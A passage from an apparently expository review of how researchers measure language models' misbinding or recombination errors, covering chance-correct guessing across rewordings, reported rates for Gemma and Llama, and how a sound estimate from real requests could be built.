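1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

and in 30 attempts it is 98%. The test would usually classify its guesses as semantic illusions, even though the model holds no link. A model that had firmly attached one noun's action to another would give the same wrong answer every time, and the test would label that swap a confabulation.

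This problem is smaller for open trivia questions, where a random guess is seldom right. But for the typical question classed as a semantic illusion, only 17% of 30 rewordings produced the right answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama. Such rare right answers show that the model has some access to the fact, but they don't show a stable link. Researchers could learn more about binding from the rewordings if they also recorded which wrong answer the model gave each time. If the model gave the value belonging to the same other entity on every attempt, that would suggest a swap, whereas a different value each time would suggest guessing.

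### How common the errors are in ordinary use

None of these studies supports a reliable estimate of how often recombination errors occur in ordinary use, because the rates depend heavily on the material. Values from another category made up less than 1% of the errors in the update streams, where the categories made such answers less likely. Misbinding affected 6–34% of questions about photographs that Xu and colleagues chose because they contained similar objects. The biographies all concerned ambiguous names, and many of the agents' tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

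*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reviewed papers on hallucination from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that most reported a single error rate covering different kinds of mistake. Readers cannot tell from such a rate how many false statements contained another entity's attribute.

A sound estimate would start from a sample of real requests and check each claim in the answers. For every false claim, someone would have to find out whether the wrong value belonged to another entity in the prompt, or to a related entity the model could have learned about. That search needs its own guessing baseline, because a common value such as "Paris" or "1970" will belong to some related entity by chance. One way to measure the baseline would be to count how often the same wrong values appear in texts on similar subjects that the model had not been given.
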